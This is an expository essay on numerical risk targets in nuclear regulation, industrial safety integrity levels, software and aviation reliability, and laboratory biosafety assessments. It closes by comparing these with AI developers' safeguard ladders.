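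Industry also proposed limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested that the person most at risk from a plant should face less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. Chauncey Starr, of the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, similar to the risks of everyday life, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. He argued that owners already have strong financial reasons to avoid wrecking their plants, so regulators should concentrate on measures that protect the public but not the investment, such as containment and remote sites. This argument is weaker when a company can harm others without losing much itself.

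After two workshops and a draft for public comment, the NRC adopted a version of the goals in 1983 for a two-year trial. During the trial, staff could not use the goals in licensing, and nobody could argue over them in the agency's hearings. Staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent. They added that the result depended on how the goals were applied and how uncertainties were treated, so the comparison was a weak test.

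### The 1986 goals

The final Safety Goal Policy Statement, issued in August 1986, has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should cause individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of viable competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two health objectives put numbers on the goals:

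- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The NRC chose 0.1% because it considered this low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The percentage was therefore a judgement about what neighbours could reasonably accept. Some industry commenters had argued for 1%.

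How strict an objective is also depends on whose risk is averaged. The earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. The advisory committee and NRC staff preferred 10 miles, because people closer to a plant would receive most of the significant radiation. Averaging over the larger area could have hidden a high risk to people nearby, because it included many distant residents with little exposure.

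The committee also pointed out that the cancer objective limits individual risk, not societal risk. Suppose one plant has 10,000 people within 10 miles and another has a million. If both plants exactly meet an objective of 2 in a million a year, the first causes an average of 0.02 cancer deaths a year and the second causes two. The NRC therefore has a qualitative goal for society but no numerical limit on the total number of deaths.

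In the 1983 version of its safety goals, the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks, although it intended to keep them very low. Righetti had similar difficulty estimating how many people would want to start an epidemic. Nuclear goals are therefore a better precedent for limiting accidents than for limiting deliberate misuse, the subject of most of the published AI estimates.

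The NRC compares the objectives with the mean of a plant's risk estimates rather than the median, so the figure already reflects some of the uncertainty. The policy also requires staff to examine the size of the uncertainty and to support the result with engineering arguments.

### From 0.1% to working numbers

The health objectives are percentages of other risks, so engineers first have to convert them into yearly probabilities. The derivation runs as follows:

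1. The NRC's working figure for prompt death is 5 in 10 million a year. Since this is 0.1% of the ordinary risk, it implies that an average American has about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year.
2. The figure for cancer is 2 in a million a year, which implies an ordinary risk of about 2 in 1,000.
3. To meet the objective for prompt death, a plant must keep large early releases rare. These are escapes of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate. If one happens once in 100,000 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor), the objective allows an average person within a mile a 5% chance of dying promptly when it does, because 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.
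4. To meet the objective for cancer, a plant must keep damage to the core rare. If that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, the objective allows an average person within 10 miles a 2% chance of fatal cancer from each accident, because 2% of 1 in 10,000 is 2 in a million.

The NRC uses the frequencies in the last two steps as stand-ins for the health objectives. Staff used existing risk assessments to choose a figure for large early releases that would meet the objective for prompt death without being much stricter than necessary. The figure for core damage appeared in drafts of the policy, but the NRC removed it from the final version and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

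| Level | Goal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative goals | No significant additional risk to individuals; risk to society comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity | The NRC's judgement, after workshops and public comment |
| Health objectives | Prompt death: 5 in 10 million a year. Fatal cancer: 2 in a million a year | 0.1% of the ordinary risk |
| Stand-ins | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. Core damage: 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | Plant risk assessments and engineering judgement |

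Engineers judge plants on the stand-ins partly because it is much harder to calculate whether a plant meets the health objectives. To estimate deaths, analysts have to predict how a damaged core behaves, how much material escapes, where the wind takes it and how quickly people leave. Few severe accidents have happened, so there is little data for these predictions. Estimating core damage requires none of them. It depends mainly on pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, which the plant's owner can test and improve. The advisory committee concluded in 1996 that it was impractical to rely only on the health objectives for individual plants, and that the stand-ins focused attention more sharply on safety problems.

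The two stand-ins also require an owner both to prevent core damage and to contain it if it happens. If a reactor damages its core once in 10,000 years and has a large early release once in 100,000 years, its containment must prevent such a release in nine out of ten core-damage accidents. With a health objective alone, an owner could claim that the core was so well protected that the containment hardly mattered.

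The NRC had difficulty choosing a stand-in. In 1986, it proposed that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". Staff tried to define a large release as one that could cause at least one prompt death outside the plant. In 1993, they found that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

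In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release would kill one of them, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by it. At one release in a million years, each person's yearly risk is 1 in a billion, 500 times lower than the health objective. The NRC stopped trying to define a large release and later adopted the looser figure for large early releases. An AI developer that chose a test as a stand-in for a risk limit could likewise make its tolerance hundreds of times stricter or looser without intending to.

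### How the goals affected decisions

The NRC meant its goals mainly for judging whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, not as licensing limits. The 1986 policy describes them as one factor in a decision and not a substitute for the regulations. In 1990, the commissioners considered a sample of plants whose estimated risks were lower than the health objectives allowed, but concluded that the estimates were too uncertain to use as "licensing standards or requirements". The law requires adequate protection regardless of cost, and a plant that complies with the regulations is presumed to provide it.

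The NRC's executive director for operations told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced regulations, chiefly the guidelines for backfits, which are new safety requirements for existing plants. When a plant is already adequately protected, the NRC may impose a backfit only if it would substantially increase safety and the benefit would justify the cost. Staff use core damage frequency to help screen proposed backfits, and a reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial.

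Owners can also use the numbers to ask for a change that adds risk, such as testing a pump less often. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out how the agency assesses these requests. How much extra risk the agency will consider depends on the plant's existing risk.

| Increase in core damage, per reactor-year | Increase in large early releases, per reactor-year | Usual response |
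|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers the request without requiring an estimate of the plant's total risk |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers the request only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | Would not normally consider the request |

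Suppose a plant's owner wants a change that raises core damage frequency by 3 in a million per year. If the existing frequency is 40 in a million, the new total is 43 in a million, below the guideline of 100 in a million, and the NRC will consider the request. If the existing frequency is 98 in a million, the same change takes the plant over the guideline, and the owner would have to reduce the risk elsewhere first.

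The cap on total risk prevents much of the build-up that a purely marginal standard allows. It is weaker for very small changes, because the owner may not have to calculate the total. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would together add 9 in a million, so the guide also covers tracking cumulative changes. If a plant's risk appears to be well above the guideline, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce it.

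Passing the risk test is one of five conditions. The change must also preserve defence in depth, keep enough safety margin, allow the owner to monitor its effects, and comply with the regulations unless the owner is seeking an exemption. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one failure or one mistake in the analysis does not lead to disaster. Safety margin is the gap between the conditions engineers expect and those the equipment can survive.

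An invented example shows why the NRC does not rely on the number alone. Suppose a plant's owner estimates that the core will be damaged once in a million years and asks to remove the containment. Even if every such accident caused a large early release, the estimated release frequency would be a tenth of the guideline. But if the estimate were 100 times too low, releases would happen once in 10,000 years, ten times the guideline. With a containment that stops nine out of ten releases, the same error would put the release frequency at the guideline.

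The boundaries in the guide are "intentionally blurry". The closer a result is to a boundary, the more closely the NRC examines the request, and it can accept a request with a result slightly over the line or reject one with a result slightly under it. The guide is stricter about changes that owners may approve themselves, where a result over the line does not meet the guidelines. This distinction is sensible because an owner has a reason to interpret a blurry boundary generously. A similar rule for AI would give a company less discretion over its own number than it would give an outside body.

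### The limit and the objective in Britain

The British system sets two numbers for each risk and imposes a duty to keep reducing risks that fall between them, similar to the American advisory committee's 1980 proposal. The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", as the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* explains. The nuclear industry usually calls this keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, applies the same tests under either name, according to the 2026 consultation edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

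ALARP requires an operator to make an improvement unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Suppose an improvement costs £2 million and would prevent harm worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. If "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, ALARP requires the operator to pay for it, but would not if it cost £4 million. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, includes an appendix on cost-benefit analysis.

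ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020) sets two numbers for each risk, a Basic Safety Level and a lower Basic Safety Objective. For the risk that an accident kills someone outside the site, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million. If a plant's risk is between the two, such as 1 in 100,000, its operator has to show that any further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Below the objective, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty to reduce risk remains.

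Operators can exceed the upper number if they make a stronger case than usual. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of an earlier revision, explains that ONR's predecessor renamed the Basic Safety Limit the Basic Safety Level and allowed plants to exceed it if they had an "extremely robust" ALARP assessment. Only the limits set by law, which the principles mark separately, are absolute.

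The American health objective for prompt death, 5 in 10 million, is half the British objective and 200 times lower than the British level. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers only prompt deaths and averages the risk over everyone within a mile, but it shows that the NRC set its number close to the point where British inspectors stop pressing for lower risk. The NRC has never given a number for adequate protection, the American counterpart of the British level. An American plant can therefore miss the goal and still be legal, and the public can't tell from the goal how much risk would make a plant illegal.

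The burden of proof also differs. Once an American plant has adequate protection, the NRC has to show that a further improvement is substantial and worth its cost, whereas in Britain the operator has to show that an improvement isn't worth making. This difference may grow. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (*Nuclear News*, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would remove "as low as reasonably achievable", the American version of the phrase, from radiation protection regulations but leave the exposure limits unchanged.

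### How the estimates compared with events

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years, and critics challenged the study almost immediately. In 1978, a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it still recommended the study's method, particularly for comparing one risk with another. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

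The accident supported both sides. It came much sooner than a reader of the study's summary would have expected. But it began with a small loss of cooling water that operators misread, and the study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. The study's ranking of dangers was probably more reliable than its estimate of the total risk. This may be why the NRC later used risk assessment mostly to compare plants and changes, and refused to make a calculated total the legal test.

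Even comparisons between plants can change a lot when analysts revise their work. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. If Sequoyah's estimate didn't change, Watts Bar's fell by a factor of 6.5. With an error that large, a plant with an estimated accident risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, well within the guideline, could have an actual risk of about 1 in 7,700, which exceeds it. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had performed much worse in practice than risk assessments had assumed.

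The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents have melted cores at large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. If the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years were right, the expected number of accidents would be one, with about an 8% chance of three or more. At the NRC's guideline of one per 10,000, the expected number would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about a third.

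Three events are too few to settle which figure is right. They fit a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. The total also depends on what is counted. Chernobyl's reactor had a design that the NRC never licensed, and leaving it out reduces the total to two accidents. Counting damaged cores instead of accidents raises the total to five, because the tsunami at Fukushima led to meltdowns in three reactors. Estimates made for one reactor at a time can miss such events. The stand-ins also apply to each reactor separately, while a neighbour faces the risk from all the reactors on the site.

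US reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. If every US reactor were exactly at the guideline, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one by now. The record therefore doesn't show whether US plants meet the guideline, and after four decades of safety goals, outsiders still have to rely mainly on calculation to judge that.

In 1986, the NRC promised to pursue "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not occur at a US plant. But a hundred reactors that each just met the guideline would together have about a 26% chance of at least one such accident in 30 years, so the promise depends on most plants doing better than the guideline. Manufacturers adopted a stricter goal of one core-damage accident in 100,000 years for new designs in the 1980s and 1990s. The NRC praised the goal but declined to make it a requirement.

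The health objectives count deaths, but Fukushima drew attention to other harm from nuclear accidents, which can also force people from their homes and make land unusable for years. NRC staff had suggested in 2000 that a goal for contaminated land would send a clear message, but recommended against it because they couldn't predict such damage well enough. In 2012, a majority of the advisory committee supported exploring changes to the rules on economic harm. The commissioners instead asked staff to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and said that economic damage should not have the same standing as adequate protection of health. A plant can therefore meet both health objectives while posing a considerable risk to the region's economy.

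### The dispute over Part 53

The distinction between a goal and a legal limit became harder to maintain when the NRC wrote a new rule for advanced reactors. The stand-in measures were designed for light-water reactors, and "core damage" has no obvious meaning for some new designs whose fuel is already liquid. A rule covering every technology needed a different measure, and the health objectives were an obvious candidate because they concern people rather than equipment.

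The objectives had already moved closer to being requirements. In 2020, the commissioners wrote that their safety goal policy provided "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". The same year, the NRC endorsed an industry method for licensing advanced designs. It limits the total risk from all the accidents a designer considers to 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer. The method was guidance, so a company could choose a different one. Writing the same figures into a regulation would have made them binding.

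There is a good argument for putting a numerical limit in the rule. Every company would face the same test and could design to a known target from the start. The public could read the limit directly instead of working it out from technical guidance.

Much of the argument against a binding number goes back to 1990, when the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A binding number would give opponents and applicants a reason to fight over calculations that the evidence can't settle. It would also turn a goal that the NRC set well below ordinary risks into a minimum requirement, even though the 1986 policy did not treat every risk above 0.1% of those risks as significant. An inspector couldn't check compliance by observation, because if 1,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that just met the objective for prompt death, the plant would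 kill one of them on average every 2,000 years.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a report from an advocacy group that commented on the rule, distinguishes risk-informed from performance-based regulation, which helps explain this difficulty. Risk-informed regulation considers both how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. Performance-based regulation sets a measurable outcome and lets the applicant choose the method. A health objective is a good example of risk-informed regulation, but it fits performance-based regulation poorly because no one can measure the outcome at a single plant.

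The NRC published its proposed Part 53 rule in October 2024 and received 152 public submissions containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that some commenters had found earlier drafts too rigid, and that officials said they had changed a proposal on health objectives, among others.

The final rule appeared on 30 March 2026. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, traces it partly to a 2019 law in which Congress told the NRC to modernise its licensing. Companies can still use the older routes.

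The Part 53 rule lets each applicant choose its own risk figures instead of setting one that binds them all. According to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*, applicants propose "comprehensive risk metrics" and matching performance objectives, then show how the plant's design and operation protect the public. Risk assessment has a larger role than before, covering external hazards and accidents that affect several reactor modules at once. The rule does set a firm radiation limit for the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be designed to handle. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) gives it as 25 rem over two hours for a person at the edge of the site. A dose is easier to calculate than a yearly chance of death because it doesn't require an estimate of how often the accident happens.

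An applicant could presumably still propose the two health objectives, since the method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 already uses them. But the rule has the NRC judge each proposed measure and objective instead of setting one figure for every applicant. Two companies could therefore receive licences in the same year under different measures of acceptable risk, and anyone comparing them would have to find the numbers in the applications.

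## Ladders with a number on every level, and one without

The nuclear goals apply to a whole plant. In chemical works and many other industries, engineers also grade individual safeguards under an international standard called IEC 61508. It covers electronic and programmable safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its four safety integrity levels, or SILs, form a ladder in which greater danger calls for a more reliable safeguard. A University of Edinburgh course defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety function performs satisfactorily under stated conditions and within a stated period. Each level has a range for that probability.

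| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

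The two columns roughly agree for a function needed once a year. Level 3 allows at most one failure in 10 million hours, or about one in 1,100 years.

### Choosing a level for a safeguard

Suppose a control fault could burst a pressurised tank, and the plant's operator wants to know how reliable the emergency shutdown must be. With invented numbers, the calculation has four steps:

1. Tolerable frequency: the operator decides that the tank may burst at most once in 100,000 years.
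2. Unprotected frequency: without the shutdown, it would burst once in 50 years.
3. Required reduction: 100,000 divided by 50 is 2,000, so the shutdown may fail at most 1 time in 2,000.
4. Level: 1 in 2,000 falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the shutdown must meet level 3.

Other protections reduce the requirement on the shutdown. If the tank also has a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100, independently of the shutdown, the tank would burst once in 5,000 years without the shutdown. The shutdown can then fail 1 time in 20, which is level 1. ABB, an equipment maker, gives the example of a distillation column that could rupture and catch fire. Existing protections reduce the frequency of a fire to 1 in a million a year, and an extra safety function that fails 1 time in 100 reduces it to 1 in 100 million.

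In ABB's account, the operator sets the target, an engineering firm or supplier designs equipment to meet it, and the operator checks that the equipment keeps meeting it in use. The number makes this division of work possible because a supplier can build a shutdown system to level 3 without knowing how many people live near the plant. It also lets the operator compare two suppliers' systems on the same scale.

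A level differs from a risk tolerance because the risk also depends on how often the safeguard is needed. A shutdown that fails 1 time in 1,000 leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year if the plant needs it every year, but only 1 in 100,000 a year if the plant needs it once a century. The tolerance is the figure in the first step, and the operator has to choose it before doing the arithmetic. Some operators instead use a risk graph, a chart that leads from categories such as the seriousness of the harm to a level. In that case, whoever drew the chart chose the tolerance.

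### Why the ranges leave out software

The failure ranges apply to random hardware failures, according to the glossary of itemis, a software company. Engineers can count how often valves stick and sensors corrode, and they can add spares. If two valves each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000.

A mistake in the specification or the software is a systematic fault. Every copy of the program contains it and fails when the same conditions arise, so a spare copy gives no protection. The standard attaches a set of development practices to each level because its writers did not think anyone could meaningfully estimate the probability of such faults. Higher levels require more rigorous ways of specifying, writing and checking the software. A level 3 shutdown system therefore has a failure range for its valves and sensors, and a list of practices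 for its code.

Nobody has established that the practices for a level deliver the failure rate for that level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still had not agreed what they could claim about a system built with the recommended practices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, but elsewhere recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

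### How long a test would have to run

The reason is mostly arithmetic, which two papers set out in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from the best possible result, a program that never fails during the test. For a tester who starts with no other knowledge of the program, they derived this formula:

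*chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

Here *t₀* is the number of hours the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours, the chance that it runs for another 10 is 99%, but the chance that it runs for another 1,000 is only 50%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to watch the program run that long without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

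Good reasons to trust the program beforehand would shorten the test, but they would have to be very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe in a median of a million hours before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result with conventional statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of 1 in a billion during a 10-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system,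 and that an estimate based on a single failure would still be very uncertain.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so a program's record may understate how good it has become. But the common faults show up first, and the rare ones take increasingly long to find. In one set of test data analysed by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Butler and Finelli examined a program from an earlier experiment that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

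Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This would work like the two valves if the versions failed independently, but in experiments it improved reliability much less than independent failures would have, partly because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A developer who stacks several AI filters faces a similar problem when the same kind of request defeats all of them.

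How discouraging this is depends on the target and on how often a system has to act. About 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1 time in 100, and about 30,000 do the same for 1 in 10,000, as long as the trials resemble real demands. Running 300 trials is feasible for many systems, and running 30,000 is feasible for some. Butler and Finelli calculated that even the flight target would take only 16 days of testing if a system handled one input a month and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. They thought few systems on which lives depend from second to second would meet these conditions.

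Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from the same mixed picture that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that an engineer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the main doubt is then about other things, such as whether the test equipment judges each answer correctly. They also said they had not set a universal limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

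### One in a billion in aviation

Aviation has the same split between hardware and software, with a much stricter number. Koessler and colleagues report that, under US guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini show why such a strict target is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours over 30 years, so a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster. An aircraft has many such systems, and with ten of them the chance rises to about 63%.

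The target excluded software faults. Aviation's software standard, DO-178, sorts programs by the harm their failure could cause, from level A for a catastrophe down to level E for no effect on safety, and requires more checks at the higher levels. None of the levels has a failure rate, because the standard's writers looked for a way to set one and concluded that the available methods did not give results they could trust. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove the software met it. They later admitted that some people called this a caricature.

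When the Airbus A320 entered service, it relied on software for flight control in a way no earlier airliner had. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified it even though the authority's head of avionics conceded at the time that they could not fully verify that software. *Design for Validation* quotes him and concludes that the step to such aircraft was probably premature.

One response to a target that nobody can demonstrate is to rely on practices, as aviation does, and accept that the true rate is unknown. Some engineers have defended this with Littlewood and Strigini's own argument, saying that if the rate can't be proved, certifiers are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and would rather a company admit that it has limited confidence in a system, perhaps set a looser target for its first years in service, and let people decide whether that risk is acceptable.

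The other way is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to trust the software that much. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 allowed a plant's safety analysis to assume, at best, that critical software fails 1 in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the plant needs a rate of 1 in a million, a separate system has to supply the other factor of 100. A cap like this is useful even when nobody can test the failure rate, because it stops designers from claiming an arbitrarily reliable program instead of building a second safeguard.

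### Biosafety levels

Biological laboratories use a ladder whose levels don't state failure rates. Biosafety level 1 covers work with microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds limited access and protective cabinets, level 3 adds controlled airflow into the laboratory, and level 4 adds full-body suits or sealed cabinets. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) describes level 4 as necessary for dangerous and exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, for which no vaccine or treatment is available. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after this ladder.

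Biosafety levels specify what a laboratory must have and do, but they don't limit how often a microbe may escape. Suppose each experiment at level 3 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of infecting a worker. A laboratory that does ten experiments a year then has a 0.01% chance of an infection that year, and one that does 1,000 has a 1% chance, yet both comply with level 3. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, propose defining each level by the most risk an experiment may carry instead of by the type of organism, so that the riskiest experiments get the strictest protection and others avoid needless burdens.

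That would require someone to estimate the risk. The US government asked for such an estimate in two prominent cases, and both ended in dispute.

### An animal disease laboratory in Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security planned to replace an ageing laboratory on an island off New York with the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, which is in cattle country. The new laboratory would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious illness of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. Congress demanded a risk assessment for the site and withheld the construction money until the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed the assessment.

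The department's 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that an escaped virus would infect animals outside the laboratory during its 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The National Research Council thought the risks and costs could be significantly higher. The assessment had left out, among other things, the daily cleaning of the rooms that hold large animals. Congress ordered a second assessment and withheld the money again.

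The second assessment, in 2012, put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11% over 50 years, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. The first assessment's estimate was equivalent to about 1 in 42 a year. The estimate had therefore fallen roughly 1,100-fold in two years, although the new one covered 142 possible events and the old one came from only two. If an outbreak cost $9 billion to $50 billion, expected annual losses fell from between $200 million and $1.2 billion to between $200,000 and $1.1 million. Either estimate might have been useful for deciding how much to spend on safeguards, but they would have justified very different budgets.

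More complete building plans may explain part of the drop. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) attributed much of the rest to questionable assumptions. The assessors assumed, with little justification, that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar places. They treated failures as independent when one could cause another, and they described optimistic inputs as conservative. If three inputs are each ten times too low, their product is 1,000 times too low, which would account for nearly the whole difference between the two assessments.

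The committee also thought the second assessment had overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly by ignoring the strength of the building. The assessment ranked them about 20 times as likely to cause a release as everyday operations, whereas the 2010 assessment had attributed releases to human error. The committee called the work "technically inadequate in critical respects" but added that its flaws did not mean the laboratory was poorly designed. The government later built the laboratory.

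No biosafety rule contained a figure to compare 70% or 0.11% with, so even a perfect estimate would not have settled whether to build. But to make the estimates, the assessors had to write down their assumptions about human error, which reviewers could then challenge. A statement that the laboratory would operate at level 4 would have given the reviewers far less to check.

### Estimating the risk of a pandemic from research

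The second case concerned "gain-of-function" experiments, which alter a virus and can make it more infectious or deadly. According to NSABB (2016), the government's advisory board on biosecurity, federal funding for such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had been on hold since October 2014 while officials weighed the risks. The National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess those risks.

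The government asked Gryphon for the absolute risk of an accident. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, instead assessed how much riskier the altered viruses were than natural ones. Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on it, later explained that the data for an absolute figure did not exist. Human error was the largest source of risk, but they found only one set of error measurements from a biological setting, a study of how often animals bite veterinary technicians. For the rest they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The country had no complete record of laboratory accidents and apparently no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

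Gryphon's draft included a rough illustration of absolute risk. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three had happened unnoticed. On that guess, a laboratory accident would start a global pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, written for an arms control group, used the same guess to estimate the risk from one laboratory working on bird flu altered to spread through the air between mammals:

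1. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.0015 per laboratory per year.
2. With precautions like those for SARS, the figure is 0.03 times as high, or 4.5 in 100,000.
3. Gryphon put the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at about 0.4%, which gives 1.8 pandemics per 10 million laboratory-years.
4. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would kill about 90 million people.

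Multiplying the last two results gives 16 expected deaths a year for each laboratory. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that many expected deaths, and that the government should ban the research. He also objected to describing the risk as one pandemic in so many years, because a long interval sounds safe if the reader doesn't consider how many people would die.

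His figure depends on two disputed inputs. Klotz himself thought that Gryphon's 0.4% might be 50 times too low, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic directly, which would raise the 16 deaths to 820. The fatality rate is even less certain. The World Health Organization's figure for natural bird flu was 60%, other scientists put it at a small fraction of 1%, and nobody knew the rate for the altered strains. If the rate were 0.1%, the 16 deaths would fall to about 0.3. If it were 60% and the 0.4% were 50 times too low, they would rise to nearly 10,000. The highest of these results is about 30,000 times the lowest, even with all of Klotz's other steps unchanged.

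Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that without absolute figures, the debate kept returning to unanswered questions about how much risk was acceptable, which distracted people from the policy at issue. They recommended collecting the missing data through studies of human error and a national system for reporting accidents and near misses without blame.

Their model was aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The government then set up a no-fault reporting system, and by about 2016 the accident rate was a third of its early 1970s level. Better aircraft and training surely account for some of the improvement, but an industry that records its near misses can at least check its estimates against those records.

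### What AI developers have copied

AI safeguard ladders are more like biosafety levels than safety integrity levels, because they require protections without stating how often those protections may fail. When Anthropic switched from lists of controls to arguments about results, it did not add a failure rate.

Even the ladders that include numbers omit the tolerable frequency and unprotected frequency needed to judge whether those numbers are strict enough. xAI's pass mark of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests answered would be level 1 on the industrial scale, the weakest. That might be enough for a minor danger and far too little for a pandemic, but without the two frequencies, nobody outside the company can work out whether it is enough for a given danger, or tell whether the company has done so itself.

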